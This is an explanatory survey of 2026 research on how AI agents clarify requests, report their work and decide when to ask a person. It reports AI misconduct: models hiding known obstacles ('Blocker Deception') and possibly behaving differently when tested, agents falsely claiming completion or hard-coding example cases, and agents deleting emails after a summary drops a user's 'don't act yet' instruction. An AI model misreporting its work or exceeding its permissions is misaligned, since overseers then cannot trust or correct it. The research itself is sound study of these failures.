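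To give agents credit for clarifying things early, *ClarEval* uses a score called efficiency-adjusted recall:

EAR = (1/|*P*|) Σ 1 / log<sub>2</sub>(*t*<sub>p</sub> + 1)

*P* is the set of missing conditions, and *t*<sub>p</sub> is the turn in which the agent clarified condition *p*. Conditions the agent never clarified add nothing to the score. If two conditions are missing and the agent clarifies one in the first turn and the other in the third, it scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen3-Coder both recovered 64% of the missing conditions, but Qwen2.5-Coder took more turns and scored 0.37, while Qwen3-Coder scored 0.46. Qwen2.5-Coder tended to ask about one detail, such as the type of data, wait for the answer, and only then find that the sort order was missing too.

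### Requirements the person does not know about

Asking people questions cannot reveal a requirement they are unaware of. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a feature that retries the payment. The owner doesn't know that the first payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. An agent could learn this by reading the shop's logs.

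In 56% of 100 sessions examined from *SWE-chat*, the opening instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project itself. For these, the agent might have needed only to look more carefully at the files instead of asking the user.

Liu and colleagues then built a test around such requirements. A task has a set *R* of true requirements, and the user starts with a partial and possibly mistaken understanding of *R*. The agent forms its own estimate from the instruction and the project. Each requirement *r*<sub>i</sub> is either met by the finished work *x* or not, and the outcome is the product

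*U*(*x*) = *r*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) × *r*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) × … × *r*<sub>n</sub>(*x*)

which is 1 only if the work meets all of them. The agent can find a missing requirement in the project before it delivers anything. Otherwise the user discovers the problem by using the finished work, and sends a new instruction.

The test has 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the tasks at the first attempt when it received the full specification, but only 11% when it received the user's partial instruction. With the partial instruction and three rounds of feedback, it completed 30%. The eight strongest models all scored between 53 and 67 percentage points lower at the first attempt with the partial instruction than with the full specification.

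The size of the drop depends on how much the researchers left out. The opening instruction never covered more than two of the five requirements, and in 39% of tasks it covered none, so these figures do not show how often ordinary requests fail. The causes of failure are more informative. In 21 of 100 failed runs that the researchers audited, the agent left a problem unfixed after running a check that printed it. In another 25, it followed a rule it had made up instead of the one documented in the project.

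Most earlier tests could not have measured this. In ten of the thirteen that Liu and colleagues compared, including SWE-Interact, the user knows all the requirements. In two from 2026, DiscoverLLM and Interactive Task Alignment, the user's intent takes shape during the conversation, but nothing in the project can reveal it. An agent in either test can reach a shared understanding with the user only by talking, whereas the shop owner and the agent also need to look at the logs.

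### Understanding the answer

The agents in *SWE-Clar* usually understood a requirement once the client had stated it in full. GPT-6 Astra later explained 94% of such requirements correctly and 3% wrongly. Across the nine models, the share of wrong explanations ranged from 2.8% to 6.4%, and the share of incomplete ones from 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 14.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For the strongest agents, misunderstanding a fully stated requirement was a much smaller problem than ending the conversation before the client had stated it.

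But people often describe a problem without stating the rule behind it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, simulated users gave feedback this way. For example, a shop owner would report that an order had been charged twice without saying that each order must be charged exactly once. The eight strongest models fixed 45% of the reported problems in the next version and another 15% in the one after. They left the remaining 40% unfixed in both, although they met 84% of those requirements when the specification stated the rule.

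The most common failure was to fix the reported case without following the broader rule behind it. Ruth's agent would make the same mistake if she complained about the stairs at Tuesday's museum and it replaced the museum but left a steep walk in Wednesday's plan. Before changing the plan, the agent could restate the rule it had inferred, such as "I'll avoid long flights of stairs on all four days", so that she could confirm or correct it.

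### Carrying the answer into the work

An agent can understand a requirement and still write code that violates it. One task in *SWE-Clar* required the software to return an error for malformed data and an empty result for a valid but empty history. GPT-5.6 Luna stated this rule correctly, but its program first converted all input into a list. This turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list, so the program returned no error.

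The opposite happened on another job, where Luna's answer about filtering a list left out what should happen when nothing matches, but its program handled that case correctly. Luna may have worked out the missing detail while writing the code.

Li and colleagues matched each answer with the test results for the same requirement. GPT-6 Astra's software failed the tests for about 11% of requirements, and Astra had correctly explained more than two-thirds of those (7.6 of the 11.1 percentage points). Luna's software failed for about 18%, and Luna had correctly explained only about a third of those (6.1 of the 18.2 points). Most of Luna's failures therefore involved requirements it had not fully understood, while most of Astra's involved requirements it could explain but did not implement correctly.

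This comparison may overstate how much Astra knew while it was coding. The answers came from a separate run, in which it was asked about each requirement in turn. During coding, it had to remember all of them without a prompt. Before the agent delivers its work, a person can ask it to list the requirements again and name the check it ran for each one.

The two cheaper models did worse when they could switch between coding and asking questions. GPT-5.6 Luna's implementation score fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%, and their clarification scores fell too. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers. They may also have asked less before committing to a design.

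### How a wrong report weakens control

The agent's reports matter to control because people can correct only the problems they know about. Suppose the page with the hotel's cancellation terms fails to load, and Ruth's agent books the room anyway. A progress report sent before the booking would let her look up the terms herself or choose another hotel. If the final summary said "I could not confirm that the room is refundable", she could still call the hotel. If it said only "Hotel booked", she would have no reason to check the terms.

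She still has the authority to cancel, but she does not know there is anything to decide. People check some work even when nobody has pointed out a problem, but a confident summary gives her less reason to. In the meantime, she may book trains to match the hotel dates, which would make the mistake more expensive to correct.

An omission is harder for the user to catch than a false statement. She can check the claim "The room is refundable" against the booking confirmation, but if the agent leaves out an obstacle, she would have to suspect a problem before she could look for it.

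### Omitted obstacles

Omissions of this kind increased in one recent generation of models. OpenAI's announcement *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the models, uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this behavior.

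*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that document, quotes its summary, which describes the omitted obstacles as "known". The models had encountered the obstacles and left them out of the report, so better error detection alone would not have prevented the omissions. On most of the other alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. A model can therefore get better at its work, or behave no worse while doing it, and still become less reliable at reporting what it did.

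OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced the omissions, so the models can evidently report obstacles much more often than they do by default. These instructions are part of the harness, so a company that builds its own agent on the same models would need to write and test similar ones. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. If a model reports more openly when it suspects a test, its omission rate in everyday work could be higher than the measured rate.

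### Unsupported claims of completion

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' reports on much harder work. The researchers asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. When the task was to build a new agent or add features to an existing one, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished product on six hidden cases that covered other parts of the same requirement. They tested five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.6.

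Wang and colleagues compared coding agents' final reports with the agents' own logs, files and feedback. These records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an agent's score, about 15% overall. They contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure, so these agents' admissions of failure were more reliable than their claims of success.

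That rate is much higher than the 1.8% that Transluce found in *SWE-chat*. The two rates are defined differently, and the tasks in *AgentSWE* were so hard that the agents had far more failures to report. The agents also had known faults to disclose. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten attempts to add features to an existing agent, the final version still violated a requirement that had been flagged in feedback during development.

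In 13 of the 33 cases in which a coding agent delivered new features for an existing product, the resulting agent also made false reports, claiming outcomes that its own records contradicted. One such agent was meant to update documentation in five categories. It left four of them empty in every hidden case but declared its run complete. A user who asks a coding agent to build another agent can therefore receive a misleading report about the product from the coding agent, and later more misleading reports from the product itself.

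An accurate report can also mislead if it covers too little. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases at the end of development, but they averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. In one of them, the coding agent had written the two examples into the program. A customer who saw only the example score and took it as a measure of the whole product would greatly overestimate the product. A useful summary would also list the parts of the requirement that nobody had tested.

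Reading the code would probably not have revealed the problem. The researchers had a language model grade the newly built agents' source code without running it. Excluding Qwen3.6, whose code and results were both the weakest, agents that failed every hidden case averaged 44.2 for code quality, and the other agents averaged 45.8.

The researchers also told the coding agent to write extra test cases and run its product from start to finish. The average score on PDF translation rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between runs, and the score for turning documents into slides barely changed. For now, a customer who wants to know whether such a product works has to run it on cases the coding agent has not seen.

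## Keeping track of the shared work and the partner

An agent can understand a request, report its work accurately and still make mistakes because its information about the task is out of date. Suppose Ruth has told her agent not to book anything until she confirms. An hour later she changes Thursday's hotel in the shared itinerary and starts looking up trains herself. To carry on sensibly, the agent has to notice the new hotel, remember that it may not book yet, and realize that Ruth is handling the trains.

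The agent therefore has to keep track of three things: the state of the workspace, what it and Ruth have agreed, and what Ruth knows and intends. It can correct mistakes about the workspace at any time by rereading the itinerary. Ruth's instruction not to book exists only in the conversation, so the agent loses it if that part of the conversation drops out of the model's input. Her plans for the trains may not be written down anywhere, and the agent has to infer them from what she says and does.

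### When the person edits the files

A coding agent learns about files through its own tool calls. The text it reads stays unchanged in the model's input, so it goes out of date as soon as the person edits the file. Such edits are common. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, found that users changed code in 59.0% of *SWE-chat* sessions.

Their benchmark, SWE-Touch (August 2026), measures how agents cope when the user's edit is wrong. It uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that show whether a repair works. Each edit goes through four steps:

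1. Three models try to repair the bug, and a program picks out the lines of code that their attempts have in common.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the bug report, the code around those lines and the correct repair. It then writes a small edit that looks reasonable but rests on a mistaken idea of what the code should do.
3. The tests run on the code with the edit, with the correct repair, and with both.
4. When the agent under test reads or changes the lines in question, the harness applies the edit and delivers a message in which the user claims to have fixed the problem. This can happen up to three times in a run.

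The third step checks that the edit really conflicts with the task. If *V* is 1 when the code passes the tests and 0 when it fails, the researchers look for edits with

*V*(code + edit) = 0, *V*(code + repair) = 1, *V*(code + edit + repair) = 0

For 150 of the benchmark's 192 user edits, the edit alone does not solve the task, the correct repair alone does, and the repair stops working once the edit is in place. Adding the correct repair and ignoring the user's code is therefore not enough. For the other 42 edits, the correct repair could not be applied to the changed code, so the combination could not run. The remaining eight tasks had only a message.

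In one task, a function in the web framework Django saved a renamed record to the default database instead of the intended one. The correct fix was to specify the intended database in the save command. The simulated user instead added a check that stopped the function for every database except the default. GLM 5.1 corrected the save command but left the check above it, so the function still did nothing for the databases that needed the fix.

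The table shows the resolve rate, the percentage of tasks where the final code passes all the tests, averaged over three runs. Tan and colleagues calculated the changes before rounding.

| Model | Working alone | With conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
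| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

The nine models lost 7.7 points on average, with losses ranging from 1.3 to 16.5 points. The two strongest models lost the least, but among the other seven, a good score alone was a poor predictor of the loss. For example, MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth.

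Unexpected edits alone did not hurt performance. In a control condition, the simulated user made a small edit that was a real step toward the repair, and the average resolve rate of seven models changed by only 0.1 points. Conflicting edits lowered the same models' average by 7.2 points. The helpful edit came only once per task, but that is unlikely to explain the difference, because in a separate comparison MiniMax M2.7 lost as much from one conflicting edit as from three.

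Agents also scored lower on two sets of 25 longer tasks, by an average of 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.8's score did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro but fell 10 points on DeepSWE. With two runs per task, 10 points is only five runs out of 50, so these figures are much less certain than the main results.

### Why the wrong code survived

Tan and colleagues examined 526 runs in which an agent failed a task that the same model had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced it with something else wrong, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of the connected code. GPT-5.5 assigned these labels in two separate passes, which agreed 94% of the time.

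Retained code accounted for more than 70% of these failures for both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude more often removed the edit and then wrote a faulty replacement.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 took the user's messages for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. It ignored the messages and wrote the correct repair itself, but it never removed the user's code, which was already in the file. The file ended up with the repair followed by three copies of that code. The model's own check then seemed to succeed because the model mistook the faulty behavior for the intended behavior.

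### Deferring to a mistaken user

SWE-Touch also tests undue deference, because the simulated user vouches for the edit. The user still wants the bug fixed but is wrong about whether their code fixes it, which the agent can check by running the code. The user's messages become more insistent. They first ask the agent to build on the edit, then say they have already checked the code, and finally tell the agent to stop reverting it.

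A further control suggests that the insistence had little effect. On four models, messages without an edit changed the resolve rate by between −2 and +3 points, while silent edits lowered it by 1 to 9.5 points. MiniMax M2.7 solved 76.5% of tasks without edits, 67.0% with silent edits, and 64.5% with both edits and messages. These are single runs, so the 2.5-point difference between the last two could be chance. An agent that keeps a silent edit has no instruction to defer to, and may think the code is part of the original project. The 63.3% figure therefore includes both deference and failure to notice the change.

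The scoring also has a drawback as a measure of collaboration. To pass, an agent usually has to remove or rewrite code the user told it to keep, and it gets the same score whether or not it explains the change. If Ruth insists on a train that doesn't run on Sundays, she would want the agent to show her the timetable rather than swap the train without telling her.

### Requirements that arrive over many turns

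An agent learns about its agreements with the person from messages spread over the whole conversation, and later messages can add to, change or cancel earlier ones. The agent can lose a requirement that still holds, or keep following one that the person has dropped. *TurnFlow* (2026) includes a test of the second error, in which someone planning an anniversary dinner starts with several restrictions for the guests. Two of these later stop applying, and the agent should no longer plan around them.

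*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform when requirements arrive gradually. Agents received 75 coding tasks with complete instructions, then the same tasks with a simulated user that opened with a vague request. The simulated user was modeled on the most common type in *SWE-chat*, an experienced developer who writes short messages and criticizes details. It could read the agent's files, and it raised one problem at a time until it had conveyed its requirements. The same tests scored both versions.

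In these June 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% of tasks to 26.7%, and GPT-5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. Both took more than three times as many steps.

GPT-5.5 then labeled the causes of 287 failed runs, with more than one label allowed per run. About a third of the labels were forgotten requirements, another third were technical bugs, and about 14% were misunderstandings. In one case, the user wanted a messaging program to notify a component whenever that component lost its active role. Later the user asked for a command to hand the role to another component, with the same notification. The agent wrote the command but left out the notification.

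The label "forgotten" covers any earlier requirement that the agent never implemented, so it does not show whether the model lost the information or kept it but failed to use it. Agents also write bugs when they have complete instructions. The researchers did not label those failures, so the labels cannot show how much of the drop comes from forgetting.

### How much depends on the simulated user

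Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral simulated user, which gave the requirements more readily when the agent asked. In a published example, this user's opening message contains nearly the whole specification. The table compares single runs of the 75 tasks, with Claude Opus 4.7 simulating both users.

| Agent | Complete instructions | Neutral user | Demanding user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
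| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

For the two best agents, at least three-quarters of the drop already occurred with the neutral user, although those conversations were only about half as long. Spreading the requirements over many turns therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop. More of it comes from something both kinds of conversation share, such as details that the simulated user leaves out or rewords.

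About 12% of the failure labels were for a requirement that the user never mentioned to the agent. In one task, the tests expected a function to work with one input and a built-in list of approved websites, but the user had described only a version with two inputs. The agent had no way of knowing about the other version, and the researchers count such cases as faults in the benchmark.

The results also depended on which model played the user. With GPT-5.5 as the demanding user, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30.7% of the tasks instead of 22.7%, although the conversations were much longer. As the user, GPT-5.5 ran about 90 commands per session to inspect the agent's files, compared with 19 for Claude Opus 4.7, and may have caught more of what was missing. When GPT-5.5 was the agent, the same change lowered its score slightly, from 25.3% to 24.0%.

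### When a summary replaces the conversation

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches this limit, the harness usually has a model summarize the work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary. This is called compaction, and it can make the agent lose an agreement that the summary leaves out.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails afterwards, having received only a message such as "continue".

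The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was kept (8%). Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so a reminder did not guarantee that the agent would comply.

Across a larger set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were small, and results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the instructions, depending on the type of conversation.

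Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on top of the original. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth left out about two. The researchers triggered compaction much earlier than these models need, so ordinary sessions would go through fewer summaries.

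They also ran compaction on real *SWE-chat* sessions. Instructions about how to work or what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of what it is building from the files, but not an instruction like "don't touch the tests". For the two models that can read the most text, earlier compaction made no measurable difference to task scores, so a test that scores only the finished product could miss the loss of these instructions.

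Wang and colleagues tested a fix that stores the user's standing instructions separately and attaches them to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the instructions. For Ruth's agent, "don't book until I confirm" would then remain in place through any number of summaries. The harness would also need to delete the instruction once she confirms, or the agent would keep waiting for permission it already has.

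### What the partner knows and intends

The agent cannot look up what a person is thinking. It has only their messages, edits and perhaps notes from earlier sessions, all of which can become outdated without any visible change. For example, Ruth's knee may have healed by her next trip. *Momento* (2026), a multi-session test with simulated customers, found that agents failed mainly because they treated earlier sessions as a reliable guide to the customer's present situation.

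*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied how well agents keep track of one another. After every action, the researchers asked each agent about the state of the task, its partners' intentions, its own reasoning, and how confident it was that the group had the same understanding. The partners were also agents, so the results are only indirect evidence about work with people.

In one task, a guide sees a route on a map and describes it in text to a follower, which draws it. When the guide could watch the drawing, the accuracy of GPT-5.5's routes rose from 0.52 to 0.98. The follower had never corrected its drawing before, but now about a third of its drawing actions were corrections. Two other models also improved, but Qwen3.6 got worse. A weaker model, Llama 4, told its follower to continue south toward a stone wall without checking whether the wall was on the follower's map.

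Agents can become more confident while cooperating less. In an investment game, each agent could keep its money or put it into a shared pool. When the group grew to nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with instructions based on theories of collaboration made 64.3% of their investments in the pool, down from 83.1%, while their average confidence rose from 0.81 to 0.86. That confidence may still have been justified. In one uncooperative run, the agents correctly understood that everyone planned to keep their money, and each decided to do the same. A confidence score alone cannot show whether an agent is right about its partner, so someone has to compare the agent's account of the partner's plans with the partner's own.

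### Handing off and joining in

A person's role can change several times during one piece of work. Son and colleagues built a second version of their design agent, called CLEO, and recorded 12 professional designers using it. They divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. A turn could contain several kinds of behavior:

- In 69.4% of turns, the designer left the agent to work and did something else for at least part of the time.
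- In 70.2%, the designer watched without stepping in.
- In 33.7%, the designer worked on the canvas alongside the agent or reused its unfinished work.
- In 26.7%, the designer gave new spoken instructions.
- In 7.1%, the designer stopped the agent.

The same behavior could have different causes. Designers often turned away because their own work was more important at that moment, so turning away was not good evidence of whether they approved of the agent's work. Some watched closely because they did not yet know what the agent could do, while two watched so they could finish their own part at the same time. An agent will often be wrong if it treats silence as approval or attention as a wish to step in.

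Designers joined in to correct poor work, but also because they wanted a usable result sooner or were ready to refine details. Their edits called for different responses from the agent. Some designers completed a subtask the agent had not reached, so it should cross that subtask off its list. Some copied an unfinished design to develop separately, and the agent should leave the copy alone. Others changed one element to show what they wanted elsewhere, so the agent should consider making the same change there.

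An agent can tell these cases apart only if it knows who changed what. The earlier version tracked the canvas without separating the designer's changes from its own. CLEO lists the two separately and revises its plan only when the designer's changes conflict with it or suggest a new direction. Son and colleagues did not compare the two versions on the same tasks, so their study doesn't show how much this separation helped.

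### Notifications, rereading and tests

An agent that receives a change notification learns that its record is out of date, but not what the change means. Collaborative Gym sent these notifications, and 40% of its real sessions still contained failures of situational awareness. The messages in SWE-Touch are poor evidence about notifications because they also included assurances that incorrect code was correct. A neutral notice that the user had changed certain lines might have helped more, but SWE-Touch did not test one.

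*AgentRoom* (2026), a shared workspace for several coding agents, goes further by letting an agent claim a file before working on it and rejecting any other agent's claim to the same file. This prevents collisions, but it might be too strict for a person working with an agent, since the designers who worked alongside CLEO often wanted to change what the agent was working on.

Rereading a file before editing it shows the agent the current text, but the agent still has to decide whether that text is right. In one SWE-Touch run, GPT-5.5 listed the recent changes, found the user's edit and decided to build on it, but the final code failed. Reading more often did not reliably help either. In a small sample of runs, Kimi K2.6 read files more than three times as often as GPT-5.5 after the last edit, but removed or replaced the edit slightly less often (in 80% of runs, compared with 90%).

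Tests can show whether the changed code works if they cover the behavior the edit affects. In the sampled runs where agents opposed the user's edit, the number of tests made no visible difference, since successful and failed runs both had a median of one. The expected result also has to come from the task, not from the current code. Otherwise, the agent can accept a faulty result as intended, as Claude Opus 4.8 did. After Ruth changes the hotel, a useful check would confirm that the new room is refundable and that the trip still costs less than 900 euros, rather than recheck the museum opening hours.

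### Turning corrections into lasting rules

If Ruth has told the agent once that she wants a refundable room, she shouldn't have to repeat it on every trip. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that storing a correction doesn't ensure that an agent follows it. They tested six models on 19 tasks from one person's past work with coding agents, checking whether the models followed 29 preferences that the person had already expressed in corrections.

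| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with checks during the work | 70.1% |

Even when given the relevant rules, the agents violated almost half of the preferences. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then did not follow it, and others treated the rule as less important than finishing the task.

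In response, the researchers built TellOnce, a system that turns a correction into a rule with a defined scope. It first determines whether the correction should last and where it applies, for example to one project or to all work. It then compares the new rule with existing ones, so that a later correction can revise an earlier one instead of contradicting it. Where possible, it also prepares a check for the rule, which it activates only if the check gives the right answer on examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside its scope. In later tasks, a failed check can block an action or send the work back for revision. The person's current instructions take precedence over stored rules.

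The researchers trained the system on corrections from simulated users, then tested it on new tasks without further corrections. With GPT-5.6 Sol on ClawArena, a set of tasks in which information changes along the way, the share of answers that violated a preference fell from 100% without memory to 39.2%. On travel planning, it fell from 56.2% to 12.6%. Task scores stayed about the same.

Much of this improvement came from having clearly written rules at all. On ClawArena, giving the agent the full list as text lowered violations to 58.7%, and selecting the relevant rules and checking them lowered violations further to 39.2%. On travel planning, the full list alone lowered violations to 16.9%, so a designer with limited resources could reasonably start with the list.

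Lasting rules can become outdated too. TellOnce can revise its rules, but Zhou and colleagues tested this mostly in isolated cases, not over long periods in which people repeatedly change their minds.

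## Deciding whether to ask, act or defer

After reading its instructions, the files and any stored rules, an agent may still lack something it needs. For example, Ruth didn't mention refunds in her request, and the agent has found a cheap room that it could book now. It can guess that the rate is acceptable, ask her about it, or leave the booking to her. The best choice depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time and effort it would take to involve her.

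In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, turned this kind of choice into a calculation. His program, LookOut, read a person's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar. From the text of a message, it estimated *p*, the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if they don't:

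expected value = *p* × (value if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if unwanted)

LookOut chose the option with the highest expected value. Here is an example with made-up values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User does not want one |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With these values, doing nothing is best when *p* is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 89%, and acting is best above that. Asking does well in the middle range because, although it is slower than a correct action, it is much less annoying than a wrong one.

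The thresholds change with the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment window does more harm, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help is worse, so the program should step in at a lower probability. LookOut let users set the values or the two thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also recommended doing less when the program is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. In the same way, Ruth's agent could shortlist three hotels instead of booking one.

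### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that already has a task usually can't do nothing, so it has to choose between acting on its best guess and asking. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong choice, *c* the cost of asking, and *q* the probability that the agent still chooses wrongly after hearing the answer. Asking is better when the expected loss from acting exceeds the cost of the question plus the expected loss that remains afterwards:

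*pL* > *c* + *qL*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*L* + *q*

Suppose Ruth would spend 60 minutes rebooking if an agent guessed wrong about refunds, and 5 minutes on a question from the agent, including the interruption. If her answer is always right, asking saves her time on average when the agent's chance of error is above 5/60, or 8.3%. If her answer is wrong 5% of the time because she misremembers her employer's policy, asking takes 8 minutes on average, and the threshold rises to 8/60, or 13.3%.

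The same question can waste time when mistakes are easy to fix. If Ruth can swap out a wrong museum in 4 minutes, a 5-minute question takes longer than fixing the mistake, so the agent should guess even if it has no idea what she prefers.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply the rule to a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task and must work out why. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. The simulated person gives the right cause 80% of the time, no useful answer 15% of the time, and a wrong one 5% of the time. If *r* is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are:

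- acting: 11 − 10*r*
- asking: 6 − 1.5*r*

Asking and acting have the same expected loss when *r*, the robot's chance of being right, is about 59%. At 40%, the robot should ask, because the expected loss is 5.4 units if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80%, it should act, because the expected loss is 3.0 units if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. If a question adds only 1 unit of loss, the robot should ask whenever *r* is below 82%, and if a question adds 10 units, it should never ask.

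The robot may also be able to find the answer itself. When it dropped an object, the best classifier that used images of the attempt identified the cause only 55% of the time, while one that used the robot's own force measurements was right 99% of the time. An agent should therefore weigh the drawbacks of asking against those of looking further, especially since the project's files could have supplied many of the requirements that *SWE-chat* users added later.

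*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of the rule, which defines the value of any question as the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. If every possible answer leads to the same action, the question has no value, however unsure the agent is. Ruth's agent may not know whether she eats breakfast, but it doesn't need to ask if every suitable hotel includes it.

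### Which decisions to hand over

When an agent defers, it also needs to consider how well the person will decide. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call the problem of choosing which cases to pass on "learning to defer". A model either makes a prediction or passes the case to a person, and training minimizes the average loss of the two together:

loss = (1 − *s*) × (loss from the model's answer) + *s* × (loss from the person's answer)

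Here *s* is 1 if the model passes the case to the person and 0 if it doesn't. An older method, rejection learning, replaces the person's loss with a fixed penalty. The model then passes on the cases it is least sure of, as though the person were equally good at all of them.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer and often misses melanomas without pigment. If the model deferred based only on its own uncertainty, it would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the model should classify them itself.

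Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all mistakes count equally, the best rule is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose an agent is 60% sure about one case, where the person would be right 50% of the time, and 90% sure about another, where the person would be right 99% of the time. It should keep the first case and hand over the second, even though it is much surer about the second. If handing over takes time, the gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy also has to be worth that time.

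*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the same rule and examines how a person could outperform the best possible prediction from the model's data. One way is to have information the model lacks, as Ruth does about her employer's policy. Mozannar and Sontag allow for this possibility.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training a model alone, and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the person's accuracy, can go wrong when the model is too simple to handle every case. In their example, an expert is always right about a large group of cases, and the model could learn to handle a smaller group. A model trained on all the cases compromises between the groups and does badly on both. The system would do better if the model learned only the smaller group and the expert handled the rest.

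Learning to defer assumes that each case has a correct answer and that the person might miss it. This assumption suits a diagnosis better than Ruth's choice between the harbour and the old town, where her decision largely determines the right answer. The framework also leaves out authority, such as her employer's right to approve spending.

Agents also make many decisions in a row, so the timing of a handover matters. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes the probability that a run will fail from whether a person stepping in now would change the outcome. A run may be almost certain to fail for a reason the person can't fix, such as a booking site that is down, and handing it over would only take up their time.

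### Agents are poor judges of their own errors

These rules depend on the probability that the agent is wrong, which agents often estimate badly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, partway through, or after reading the finished code.

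| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three-quarters through | Estimate from the finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Estimates based on the finished code were 34 to 55 percentage points too high. Confidence fell during the work about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so an agent that asked for help whenever its confidence dropped would often have asked when it didn't need help.

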